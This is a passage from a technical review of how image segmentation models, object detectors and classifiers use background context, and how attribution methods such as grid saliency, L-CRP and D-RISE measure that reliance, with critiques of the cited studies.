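Grid saliency assigns attribution only to the surroundings, so the share of attribution outside the object would be 1 for any map that is not empty. The useful measure is how much of the surroundings the map restores. A map with large values also shows reliance more directly than a gradient map does, because the search measured how the output changed when the surroundings were missing. The main doubt is whether the score fell because the model lost information or because an object on a plain background looks unusual. For the synthetic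 images described below, the researchers tried five shades of grey and kept the one that lowered the score least.

The maps are deliberately coarse because, with a fine grid, the search could find pixel patterns that raise the score without showing anything recognisable. The researchers acknowledge that even with a coarse grid, the restored area tends to be larger than necessary.

Because of the $\max$, the formula counts only decreases in the score. If blanking some water raises the score, the formula leaves out the increase, so grid saliency finds context that supports a label but misses context that lowers the label's score.

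It also cannot show which part of the object matters, because it always keeps the whole object. Hasany and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a method that starts from the object alone and widens the kept region until the model's new outline closely matches the original. The method then removes whatever it can from that region, including parts of the object, without changing the outline much. Dreyer and colleagues instead computed a context score for each of the network's internal features.

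### Digits with a planted background

Hoyer and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which surroundings a model uses, because nobody knows this exactly for real photographs. Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows a handwritten digit filled with one texture. The upper and lower halves of the background have two other textures, from a pool of 25. The model must outline and name the digit.

In the unbiased version, every texture is equally likely behind every digit. In the strongly biased version, one texture appears, in either the upper or the lower half, if and only if a particular digit is in the picture. In the weakly biased version, the texture always accompanies that digit but also appears behind other digits. The researchers repeated this for all ten digits with five textures.

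A network may not learn a bias planted in its training data, so the trained networks were tested on unbiased images. The IoU between the predicted and the true outline fell clearly for the digit tied to a texture, and fell further with the strong bias. It also fell for some similar-looking digits. With a texture tied to nine, for example, the networks did worse on fours, presumably because the texture behind a four made it look more like a nine. Grid saliency did not reveal this side effect, because the texture was evidence against "four".

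Hoyer and colleagues then used two measures on the biased test images. The detection metric is the average value of the map over the background:

$$D=\frac{\sum_{p\notin M}K(p)}{\text{number of background pixels}}$$

It is 0 if the model needs none of the surroundings and 1 if it needs all of them. The localisation metric is the fraction of the map that falls in the correct half of the background, which is written $B$ here:

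$$L=\frac{\sum_{p\in B}K(p)}{\sum_{p\notin M}K(p)}$$

Guessing would give about 0.5. The two metrics can disagree, because a method may detect that the background matters and still put the attribution in the wrong half.

Grid saliency gave clearly higher detection scores for the tied digit than for the other nine, even with the weak bias, and its localisation score was above 0.9 at both bias strengths. The researchers compared it with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. All three localised the texture about as well as guessing. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad also could not detect the bias reliably, and their scores depended heavily on the texture.

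Integrated Gradients detected the tied digit about as well as grid saliency, but it also gave high scores to digits with no planted bias. A user who didn't know which digit was tied would need a threshold to tell it from the others, and would have no obvious way to set one.

The comparison somewhat favours grid saliency. The paper's version of Integrated Gradients omits the usual multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline. It also takes absolute values, so it adds context that counts against a label to context that supports it, while grid saliency includes only supporting context. These choices may account for some of the high scores on unbiased digits.

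The localisation test is also fairly easy. The map had only 4 by 4 cells and the texture filled half the picture, so the method only had to tell top from bottom. The gradient methods mostly failed even at this, which is more striking than the 0.9.

### Riders and bicycles

Hoyer and colleagues next applied grid saliency to Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. They used the 500 validation images and a widely used network, DeepLabv3+, this time with a map of 16 by 32 cells. For each object, they summed the map's values over the restored pixels by true label, which gave the share of context saliency on road, buildings, bicycles and other classes.

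These shares mean little without a baseline, because a rider is nearly always surrounded by road and buildings whether or not the model uses them. The researchers therefore drew a wide ring around the outline of each object and computed the same shares for the ring. If the model used whatever was nearby, the two sets of shares would be similar.

Road, vegetation and buildings were prominent in the rings around riders, but the saliency was mainly on bicycles. For cars, saliency shifted from buildings and vegetation towards the road, the pavement and other cars. For bicycles, there was more saliency on the pavement than on the road.

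To study mistakes, the researchers computed attribution maps for the parts of objects that the model mislabelled. The table shows some of the shares for pedestrians and riders.

| True label | Model's label | Images | On bicycles | On buildings | On pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 22% | 11% | 2% |
| Rider | Pedestrian | 67 | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | 217 | 3% | 22% | 5% |
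| Pedestrian | Rider | 45 | 18% | 13% | 15% |

Bicycles receive 22% of the context saliency when the model correctly labels a rider and 10% when it mistakes a rider for a pedestrian. For pedestrians, the bicycle share is 18% when the model mistakes them for riders and 3% when it labels them correctly. The share is higher when the model predicts "rider", whether or not the prediction is correct, as expected if bicycles push the model towards that label.

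The table alone is not conclusive, because each row comes from different images and the mistakes have no ring baseline. The bicycles of the misclassified riders may have been smaller or partly hidden, leaving less bicycle for the saliency to fall on. One photograph in the paper makes this less likely. In it, the model labelled one cyclist's legs "rider" and upper body "person", and the bicycle was salient for the legs but not for the upper body.

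In another scene, the model labelled a pedestrian's head, shoulders and arms "rider". The saliency was on the arms and the handles of a pushchair, which look rather like handlebars. The method treats only the wrongly labelled pixels as the object, so the rest of the pedestrian's body counts as context, including any part of the arms outside that region. This may explain some of the 15% on pedestrians in the table's last row.

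These figures don't show how often the model needs context. The researchers left out images with an empty map, images where the search failed to restore at least 90% of the score, and images with no sufficiently large object. This left 249 images for cars, 39 for riders and 16 for motorcycles in the comparison with the rings. The model may therefore recognise most riders without the bicycle, and the shares may describe the minority for which the bicycle helps.

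### Bias or sensible evidence

A model can reasonably use a bicycle to recognise a rider, because the vehicle is what distinguishes a rider from a pedestrian. A model that ignored it would have to guess from posture. But Cityscapes labels the bicycle separately, so the bicycle lies outside the rider's mask and counts as background. A measure based on masks would therefore treat some of the best evidence for "rider" as a possible shortcut.

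Relying on other kinds of context is harder to justify. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) removed single objects from photographs, filled the gaps with plausible scenery and checked whether a segmentation model's labels changed elsewhere. They counted another object as affected if its IoU rose or fell by more than a set amount. Removing the cars affected the road in 21% of cases and the pavement in 22%. The model had apparently learned to distinguish road from pavement partly by where the cars were.

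Artefacts from the filling are unlikely to explain the result, because most removals had little effect on most other classes, whereas artefacts should have affected them more evenly. The same pattern also appears in unedited photographs. The model's IoU was 0.86 for road and 0.67 for pavement in 258 photographs with cars, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 in 149 photographs without cars.

When Shetty and colleagues retrained the model on images with objects removed, IoU on photographs without cars rose to 0.72 for road and 0.46 for pavement, while IoU on photographs with cars stayed about the same. The model's reliance on cars therefore probably caused some of the gap between the two groups. Most of the gap remained after retraining, and photographs without cars may also be harder for other reasons.

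The important difference between the bicycle and the car is whether the link will hold where people use the model. A rider is on a vehicle by definition, but many roads are empty, and a self-driving car that needs other cars to find the road would be dangerous. Shetty and colleagues also found that removing a plant affected the pot in 50% of cases, often because the model relabelled the pot as a bin. They call this dependence reasonable and harmless, since a pot without its plant looks like a bin. That seems a little generous, because empty flowerpots are fairly common.

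An attribution map such as grid saliency can show that the model needed the bicycle or the car, but a person has to decide whether the model should rely on that link. Editing the surroundings helps in specific cases. Hoyer and colleagues show a cow on a road that a model labelled "horse", with the saliency on the context. When they removed the surroundings, the model labelled the animal correctly, so the context had caused the error.

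With both the cow and the misjudged riders, the model found roughly the right region but gave it the wrong label. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*. They trained segmentation models on Waterbirds images with two kinds of bird, and varied how often the background matched the bird. One standard network labelled 5.7% of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird when the training backgrounds were balanced, and 12.6% when 95% of them matched. The bird's outline was affected much less, with the share of bird pixels mistaken for background rising from 2.6% to 4.0%.

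They also replaced the background with a flat colour at test time, leaving only the bird. The models trained on matching backgrounds still tended to confuse the two kinds of bird more than the other models did, although by a smaller margin. A biased background can apparently also affect what a model learns about the object itself. An empty grid saliency map therefore means that the model did not need the background in that image, but the background may still have influenced the model in training.

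In the opposite test, Achara and colleagues blanked out the bird and kept the background. The models still located the bird, with an IoU of roughly 0.80 or more. The researchers take this as a sign that the background alone is enough to find the bird, but a simpler explanation is that a flat-coloured, bird-shaped area is easy to spot.

Larger models depend less on familiar surroundings, but they still depend on them. *Stranger Things* (2026) compared the performance of current recognition models on objects in typical pairings, such as a cow with a bird, and atypical ones, such as a cow with a clock. The performance gap was smaller for larger models, but more pretraining data did not narrow it.

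### Testing segmentation heatmaps by deletion

Most later work on segmentation heatmaps used variants of Grad-CAM, and researchers usually judged the heatmaps by whether they looked plausible. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a benchmark that checks heatmaps by blanking out pixels. It uses three pretrained segmentation networks and everyday photographs from Pascal VOC and a similar dataset, SBD.

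For each image, the benchmark takes the labelled class with the most pixels and computes $s$, the model's average probability for that class inside the object mask. It then blanks the 20% of the object's pixels that the heatmap scores highest, and separately the top 20% of the pixels outside the object. With $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ for the average probability after each edit, the two results are

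$$\text{target drop}=\frac{s-s_{\text{in}}}{s},\qquad \text{off-target drop}=\frac{s-s_{\text{out}}}{s}$$

If $s$ is 0.80 and falls to 0.40 after the edit inside and to 0.72 after the edit outside, the target drop is 0.50 and the off-target drop is 0.10. Sakib and colleagues want a large target drop, as a sign that the highlighted pixels matter, and an off-target drop close to zero. They divide the absolute value of the off-target drop by that of the target drop to get a leakage ratio, which is 0.20 here.

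Unlike the outside share, the off-target drop requires a change in the model's output, and in that respect it is closer to grid saliency. A heatmap could put most of its attribution on the background and still have an off-target drop of zero, if the model doesn't use the pixels highlighted there.

A large off-target drop is less clearly a fault in the heatmap. If a model needs the bicycle to recognise the rider, a faithful heatmap should highlight the bicycle, and blanking the bicycle should lower the rider's score. The benchmark would count this as leakage, even though the heatmap correctly shows what the model depends on. Object size also matters, because for an object that covers a fifth of the image, the edit inside the object blanks 4% of the image and the edit outside it blanks 16%.

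Sakib and colleagues compared four methods: the Grad-CAM variants from 2020 and 2023, a method that masks the cells of a fixed grid one at a time and records the fall in $s$, and their own method, which combines the 2023 variant with the masking method. They did not test grid saliency.

Masking had the largest target drop and the smallest off-target effect, but it had an advantage because it builds its map with almost the same operation that the benchmark uses to score it. The 2023 variant was the fastest, and its maps changed least when the researchers added slight noise or blur to the image. The combined method fell in between, with a larger target drop than the 2023 variant in all 17 runs. When the researchers started from a blank image and put back the highest-scoring pixels, the 2020 variant came first.

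On Pascal VOC, the 2023 variant's average off-target effect depended heavily on the network. It was about 2.57 with DeepLabV3, compared with 0.27 and 0.12 with the other two. Sakib and colleagues attribute the high value to something specific to DeepLabV3. By their formula, a probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so an average of 2.57, or 257%, is possible only if blanking the background sometimes raised the object's score to several times its original value. In those images, either the highlighted background was evidence against the object, or the object's original score was so low that a small rise was a large percentage increase. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, it does not distinguish these cases from those where the model needs the background.

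The combined method had two typical failures. It covered thin structures and faint edges incompletely, and it sometimes highlighted richly textured objects that often appear alongside the target. The fixed grid is part of the cause, because a cell that covers a thin pole also covers much of what is behind it. Grid saliency has a similar problem with small objects, so Hoyer and colleagues left objects of fewer than 10,000 pixels out of their main statistics.

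## Object detectors: which internal features respond to the background

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Dreyer and colleagues found that the heatmap for a detection or a segmented object often resembles the box or outline the model predicted. The heatmap for a segmented bus, for example, covered the whole bus and didn't show whether the model had recognised it by its wheels, its colour or something else.

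Such a heatmap can also hide some of the model's use of the background. It adds up the contributions of hundreds of internal features, so a feature that responds only to the background may hardly show in the total. The researchers therefore made a separate heatmap for each feature and measured how much of each heatmap fell outside the object.

### One heatmap per channel

The L-CRP method adapts a classifier technique from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). Both methods treat each channel of a layer as one "concept", a kind of visual feature that the channel responds to.

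L-CRP first selects the output to explain. A detector's raw output is a table of candidate boxes, where each row contains a score for every class and four coordinates. L-CRP keeps the score of one class for one box and sets everything else to zero. For a segmentation model, it puts a 1 at every pixel that the model gave the chosen label and a 0 at all the others.

Relevance then passes back through the network by the usual LRP rules until it reaches the layer under study. There, L-CRP keeps the relevance of a single channel $c$ and discards the rest:

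$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

The factor $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. Below this layer, the usual rules apply again down to the pixels. The result is a heatmap of what one channel contributed to one detection.

Suppose a detection's score is 10, and three channels in the layer contribute 5, 3 and 2 units to it. Keeping only the second channel gives a heatmap that sums to 3. If 2.4 of those units fall outside the box, the channel's outside share is 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. If the other two channels each have an outside share of 0.10, the ordinary heatmap has 0.5 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 3.1 of its 10 units outside the box, a share of 0.31. That share would not look alarming, even though the second channel responds mostly to the background.

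The researchers identified what a channel responds to by collecting the images in which it had the most relevance and cropping each to the part the channel's heatmap marked. Of the two most relevant channels for the bus, one responded to wheels and the other to the yellow and black of American school buses. In a photograph of a horse jumping, a channel that responds to vertical bars was relevant to detecting the horse, and its heatmap marked the hurdle.

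A person has to name these concepts, and some channels may not have a single meaning. The 2022 paper on classifiers describes the match between channels and concepts as a simplifying assumption. The relevance is also spread over many channels, so inspecting only the top few misses much of it. With the LRP rule that Dreyer and colleagues used for most of their measurements, 80% of a layer's relevance came from 22% of its channels on average in the detector YOLOv6, and from 53% in YOLOv5.

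### The context score

The context score is the outside share of one channel's heatmap, averaged over $n$ detections of the same class:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_{p\notin M_k}R_k^+(p)}{\sum_{p}R_k^+(p)}$$

$R_k^+(p)$ is the channel's positive attribution at pixel $p$ for detection $k$, and $M_k$ is the object's mask or box. The score is near 0 when this attribution falls mostly on the object and near 1 when it falls mostly on the surroundings.

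The average has to stay within one class because the same channel can respond to the object in one class and the background in another. Dreyer and colleagues found a channel in YOLOv6 that responds to a wave-like texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. That texture belongs to the object in the bird class but to the background in the boat class. Averaging over all classes would give a middling score that describes neither class accurately.

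A channel responds to its feature wherever it appears, whether or not the response matters for the detection in question. A map of the channel's activations is simpler to produce because it needs no backward pass, but it can include responses that don't matter for that detection. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. In a photograph of several giraffes, it was active on all of them, so when the researchers used its activations to measure the context for one animal, the others counted as background. The L-CRP heatmap was mostly confined to the giraffe whose box they were explaining.

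### Checking the scores against edited backgrounds

If a channel has a high context score, its relevance should change when the background does. To test this, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the background with grey, a random colour, grey noise or coloured noise, either completely or blended half and half with the original. This gave eight edits, which they applied to 60 randomly chosen detections. With $R_k$ for a channel's total relevance before the edit and $\tilde R_k$ for its relevance afterwards, they defined background sensitivity as

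$$Q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{|R_k-\tilde R_k|}{\max(|R_k|,|\tilde R_k|)}$$

A channel that drops from 5 units to 2 has a sensitivity of 0.6, and so does one that rises from 2 to 5.

The comparison covered three layers in each of four models: two segmentation networks (UNet on the Cityscapes street scenes and DeepLabV3+ on Pascal VOC) and the two YOLO detectors. The detectors were trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between context score and sensitivity.

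| Map behind the context score | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance within the layer | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation within the layer | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The correlations for L-CRP are fairly good, but those for plain activations are only a little lower. Activations have a much larger error because they overestimate how much context each channel uses. They would be adequate for ranking channels by their use of context, but not for estimating how much they use.

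This check is weaker than it looks because it compares one attribution with another. Sensitivity measures the change in a channel's relevance, not in the detection. Under LRP, a channel receives relevance only where it is active. Replacing water with flat grey stops a water channel from responding, so its relevance falls even if the model's detection of the boat doesn't change. For the detectors, the starting relevance also equals the class score, so an edit that lowers the score tends to shrink every channel's relevance, including that of channels on the object.

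The researchers separately tested whether relevant channels affect the output. They switched off channels in order of relevance and recorded how far the output fell. On all four models, the output fell more when channels were ranked by relevance than when they were ranked by activation. The context scores use an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. This rule gives cleaner heatmaps, but in this test on the two detectors it did worse than the other two LRP rules they tried.

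### Frisbees, dogs and surfboards

Dreyer and colleagues also edited an image to see whether the detection itself changed. They had noticed that dog features were relevant when YOLOv6 detected frisbees, so they removed the dog from one photograph of a dog and a frisbee and filled the gap with plausible scenery. The model no longer detected the frisbee.

One photograph may not be representative, and the filling may have disturbed the frisbee's surroundings in other ways. They therefore ran a second test on many photographs, leaving the pixels unchanged and switching off three dog channels inside the network. The frisbee's logit (the raw class score before conversion to a probability) fell by about 6% when a dog was present and hardly changed when there was none.

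A 6% fall is small. For example, a logit of 2 would drop to 1.88, and the probability would go from 88% to 87%. The dog channels contribute to frisbee detection, but the model would presumably find the frisbee without them in most photographs. The photographs without dogs are a limited control, because the dog channels are probably almost inactive there and switching them off should do little. A stricter control would switch off three equally active channels unrelated to dogs.

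The researchers repeated the test with surfboards and people. Switching off person channels lowered the score for surfboards more than switching off surfboard channels lowered the score for people. This fits the training photographs, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. People are therefore a much more useful clue to surfboards than the reverse.

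In four of the surfboard photographs, switching off three of the layer's 512 channels made the detection disappear. The paper presents these as examples and does not report how common they are, but they show that the effect can be much larger in individual photographs than on average. This may be true of photographs where a surfboard is floating by itself.

### Hiding random parts of the image

L-CRP explains the class score of a box but not the box's position, and it requires access to the network's internals. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced D-RISE, which extends RISE from classifiers to detectors and has neither limitation. D-RISE typically makes 5,000 copies of the image, hides random parts covering about half of each copy, and runs the detector on every one.

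Each masked image produces a new list of boxes, so D-RISE has to decide how well the original detection has survived. It compares the original detection $t$ with each new candidate $j$:

$$s(t,j)=\text{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\cos(P_t,P_j)\cdot O_j$$

$L$ is the position of the box, $P$ is the list of class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the detector's estimate that box $j$ contains any object. A candidate with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object score of 0.5 gets 0.36. Because the three factors are multiplied, a candidate scores low if either its position or its class is wrong. D-RISE keeps the highest score for each masked image, and a pixel's attribution is the sum of these scores over the masks that left it visible.

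This sum needs an adjustment before anyone computes an outside share from it. Suppose each pixel is visible in half of 5,000 masks, and the best score averages 0.4 when an important pixel is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden. The score then averages 0.3 when an irrelevant pixel is visible, so the important pixel totals about 1,000 and the irrelevant one about 750. On the raw map, the outside share would be close to the background's share of the area, whichever pixels the detector relied on. Subtracting a baseline solves this, but the outside share then depends on the baseline.

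Petsiuk and colleagues instead used the pointing game, which avoids this problem. For detections by YOLOv3 on COCO, the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object's box 96.6% of the time and inside its mask 84.6% of the time, so in about 12% of detections it was inside the box but not on the object. They warn that such measures assume the detector uses only the object.

To look for patterns across a whole class, they cropped the maps around each detection, aligned them by their boxes and averaged them. For sinks, the average map was bright above the box, apparently because the detector had learned to use the tap, which COCO's annotators had not labelled as part of the sink. In another photograph, ski poles outside the box contributed to the detection of skis. The outside share counts the tap and the poles as background, but they are sensible evidence, as the bicycle was for riders in the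 Cityscapes street scenes.

### A marker planted on fire hydrants

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested whether D-RISE would find a shortcut they had planted. They put a blue dot on the top-left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in COCO and a yellow dot on the top-right corner for stop signs, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered photographs. On test photographs without dots, mean average precision fell by 11% of its usual value for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, while other classes were unaffected. The detector had learned to use the dots, though it could still recognise most hydrants without them.

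The researchers then moved the dots. A blue dot some way from the hydrant could make the detector report a nonexistent second hydrant, and D-RISE attributed this false detection to the dot. In the same photograph, the detector labelled the real hydrant a bottle, and the map for that label highlighted the top of the hydrant, which looks rather like a bottle top. When they moved the dot inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower.

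The maps did not highlight every dot. The map for one correctly identified stop sign showed no reliance on the yellow dot, while the map for a false detection on a blue sign just below showed that the detector did rely on it. This is encouraging, but the paper gives only examples and no count of how often the maps were right.

The average map for hydrants had a bright spot at the top-left corner, which could have revealed the dots to someone who didn't know about them. The outside share would have been a less reliable warning because, if the dot is centred on the corner of the box, a quarter of it lies inside and counts as part of the hydrant. Averaging works well here because the dot, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs, is always in the same place. Petsiuk and colleagues also grouped the maps for ordinary COCO photographs and found nothing similar to the tag.

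### Newer detectors and the attribution outside their boxes

More recent studies have measured how much of the attribution falls outside a detector's boxes, and the result depends heavily on the attribution method. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs of an Alaskan glacier bay. On the same 76 test images, the share of moderately and strongly highlighted pixels outside the seals' boxes was 32% with LayerCAM, 41% with HiResCAM and 51% with LIME.

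LayerCAM and HiResCAM are closely related to Grad-CAM and differ mainly in how they treat negative values. LayerCAM removes negative gradients before multiplying them by the activations, while HiResCAM sums the products before removing negative totals. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the results. The researchers' version also suppresses patches far from any detection, so its 51% would probably have been higher without this step.

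Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the seals' bodies and not on contextual shortcuts. Their evidence is that the detection disappeared in 97% of cases when they covered the seal and in 80% when they replaced it with noise. This shows that the detector needs the seal, but doesn't rule out that it also needs the ice. They never changed the wider background, and every photograph they kept for the dataset had at least one seal on floating ice. Pasting seals onto rock or open water would have tested directly whether the detector depends on the ice.

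In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) used a stricter definition of the pixels a detector uses: a minimal set that is sufficient for the detection when the rest of the image is masked. In about 62% of cases, at least one of these pixels lay outside the bounding box, although they had expected all of them to lie inside. Because a single outside pixel is enough for a case to count, this figure doesn't show how much of the evidence comes from the surroundings. The outside pixels may also be unnecessary, since the detector might have done just as well with other pixels from inside the box.

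Attention weights might also show how much a detector relies on the background. Many newer detectors are transformers, which gather information for each box from a set of points in the image and give each point a weight. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) added up the weights inside and outside the objects for three such detectors. One used ordinary attention; another used differential attention, which subtracts one attention pattern from another; and the third used their own version, which reduces the weight of image patches that match poorly. They then pasted COCO objects onto backgrounds of volcanoes, canyons, glaciers, snowy mountains and deserts, and measured mean average precision again.

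| Detector | Attention outside box | Attention outside mask | Precision, original | Precision, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 37.7% | 57.5% | 38.2% | 37.5% |
| Differential attention | 42.1% | 60.6% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Inhibited attention | 36.2% | 55.4% | 38.6% | 38.6% |

Van der Wal and colleagues take this as evidence that their method reduces reliance on the background. But the detector with the largest share of attention outside the objects lost no precision on the new backgrounds, and the only detector that did lose precision ranked between the other two on this measure. They explain that differential attention performs worse throughout. It was half a point worse on the original photographs, but no worse than ordinary attention on the new ones. Three detectors and a largest drop of 0.7 points are too little evidence to show that attention outside the object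 predicts reliance on the background.

The link may also be weak because earlier layers have already mixed information across the whole image by the time these detectors gather information for a box. A point inside the box can then contain information about the scene around it. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, nevertheless treat these detectors' attention as an explanation for each box. They also train detectors to keep their attention compact, and they count better localisation as an improvement in the heatmap. After such training, a low share of attention outside the box may show only that the training worked.

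### Objects that get no box

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on whether detectors use the background, although it does not use heatmaps. The study took COCO photographs with a single labelled object and replaced the background with other scenes. It tested five detectors, including the older, widely used Faster R-CNN and the recent YOLO26. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%. With a 227% rise, a detector that had missed 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16. False detections fell by 33% to 61%.

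The effect depended on how well the new background suited the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured this by how often object $o$ and scene $b$ occur together in a large collection of scene photographs:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(o,b)}{P(o)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(o,b)}$$

The value is −1 if the object and the scene never occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

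The researchers then checked whether the detectors had produced any candidate box in roughly the right place, however low its confidence. The table shows the changes from the original photographs for three of the five background groups.

| Background | Objects with a candidate box | Confidence of that box |
|---|---|---|
| Least associated fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
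| Most associated fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

On unsuitable backgrounds, the detectors usually failed because they formed no candidate box, while the boxes they did form kept nearly all their confidence. The small drop in the middle group suggests that pasting alone does little damage. The larger drop on the most suitable backgrounds is more surprising. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that the detectors have learned specific arrangements for familiar pairs of object and background, such as a certain scale or lighting, which a pasted object violates. In unedited COCO photographs, all five detectors also did best on pairs that occur together about as often as expected by chance, and worst on the least associated pairs.

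These losses seem to conflict with the loss of only 0.7 points that van der Wal and colleagues found. Part of the difference is the measure, since average precision fell by only about 7% to 22% in *ContextShift* while misses doubled or tripled. The other likely reason is that van der Wal and colleagues kept all the objects from each photograph, so a surfboard would still have its rider. When Zlotnikov and colleagues kept all the objects and made the background a plain colour, misses rose by only 13% on average. This fits the frisbee and surfboard tests, where the useful context was another object rather than the scenery, although the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways.

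Attribution methods have difficulty explaining objects that a detector missed. L-CRP starts from the class score of an existing box, so it can explain the surfboards that a model found but not the ones it missed because no person was present. Its context scores therefore describe only cases in which the context was good enough for detection. D-RISE can explain a missed object because the user can supply the box that the detector should have drawn. For a backpack that YOLOv3 missed, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector responded to some of the evidence but failed to detect the object at a later stage. However, if no candidate box overlaps the missed object in any of the masked images, every similarity score is zero and the map is blank.

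## ImageNet classifiers and CLIP: comparing models by their use of background

Two image classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy and still differ in how much they use the background. The Pascal VOC comparison could not fully explain such a difference, because its two models had different designs, training photographs and attribution settings. Later studies compared many models on the same images with the same procedure. Developers need such comparisons to choose between models and to judge the effect of training with object masks.

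### Noise on the object or on the background

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) compared models by adding noise to one part of the image at a time. It introduced RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a hand-drawn mask for every object.

The main comparison covered 17 models, including ResNets (a common type of convolutional network) and vision transformers, which split the image into square patches and pass information between all of them. The researchers left each pretrained model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its features to distinguish the ten classes. Every model then labelled more than 90% of the unaltered test images correctly.

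For each test image, they added random noise either to the object's pixels or to all the others, at seven noise levels. With $a_{fg}$ for a model's accuracy when the noise is on the object, $a_{bg}$ for its accuracy when the noise is on the background, and $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible with that mean. Suppose one model scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background. Its mean is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points, and its sensitivity is 20/60, or 0.33. A model that scores 40% and 60% has the same gap but a sensitivity of 0.20, because a mean of 50% allows a gap of up to 100 points. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a low value means the model depends relatively heavily on the background.

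ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to fool the model, had the lowest values, much lower than ordinary ResNets. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked background use to being easy to fool in this way. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching two altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest values. CLIP's training also seemed to lower the sensitivity in both ResNets and transformers.

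With little noise, transformers sometimes had lower values than ResNets, but their values rose with the noise while those of ResNets stayed roughly constant. Data-efficient transformers (DeiTs), which learn only from ImageNet, using heavily altered copies of its photographs, had much lower values than standard transformers. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the alterations caused this difference. But the standard transformers had also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which could equally explain it.

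A model might lose accuracy on a noisy background because it has never seen one, even if it doesn't use the background to classify images. The researchers also tried plain grey backgrounds, and the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy. Flat grey is unusual too, but the agreement between two such different edits makes it more likely that these models use the background. The same noise per pixel also adds up to more noise in a larger region, but fixing the total amount of noise instead gave almost the same results.

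The object's class also mattered a great deal. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object across models of similar size, although this was less pronounced for transformers.

### Heatmaps that did not match the noise test

Moayeri and colleagues also made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same models, kept the pixels above half the maximum and measured their IoU with the object masks. The average IoU was similar across models, despite the large differences in the noise test. None of the four other overlap measures they tried clearly separated the models as the noise test had. The adversarially trained ResNets had well-aligned heatmaps, although they were the most dependent on the background in the noise test.

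The disagreement between heatmap overlap and the noise test does not by itself show which measure is wrong, but the results with grey backgrounds support the noise test. A developer who had ranked these models by heatmap overlap would therefore probably have chosen badly.

The heatmaps were more useful for comparing classes, where IoU varied much more. The researchers ranked the images by the average attribution on the object minus the average on the background. In the lowest-ranked images, the heatmaps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. These two classes also stood out in the noise test.

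### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each image patch directly in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. Their vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Because a transformer accepts any number of tokens, they could leave one out. This is less risky than covering the patch with black or grey, since the cover itself may affect the model's output.

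If $\hat y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ is its confidence without patch $k$, the influence of that patch is

$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}$$

The researchers then compare the influence of the $n_{\text{out}}$ patches outside the object's bounding box with that of the $n_{\text{in}}$ patches inside it. They call the two results the average and the maximum token spuriosity index:

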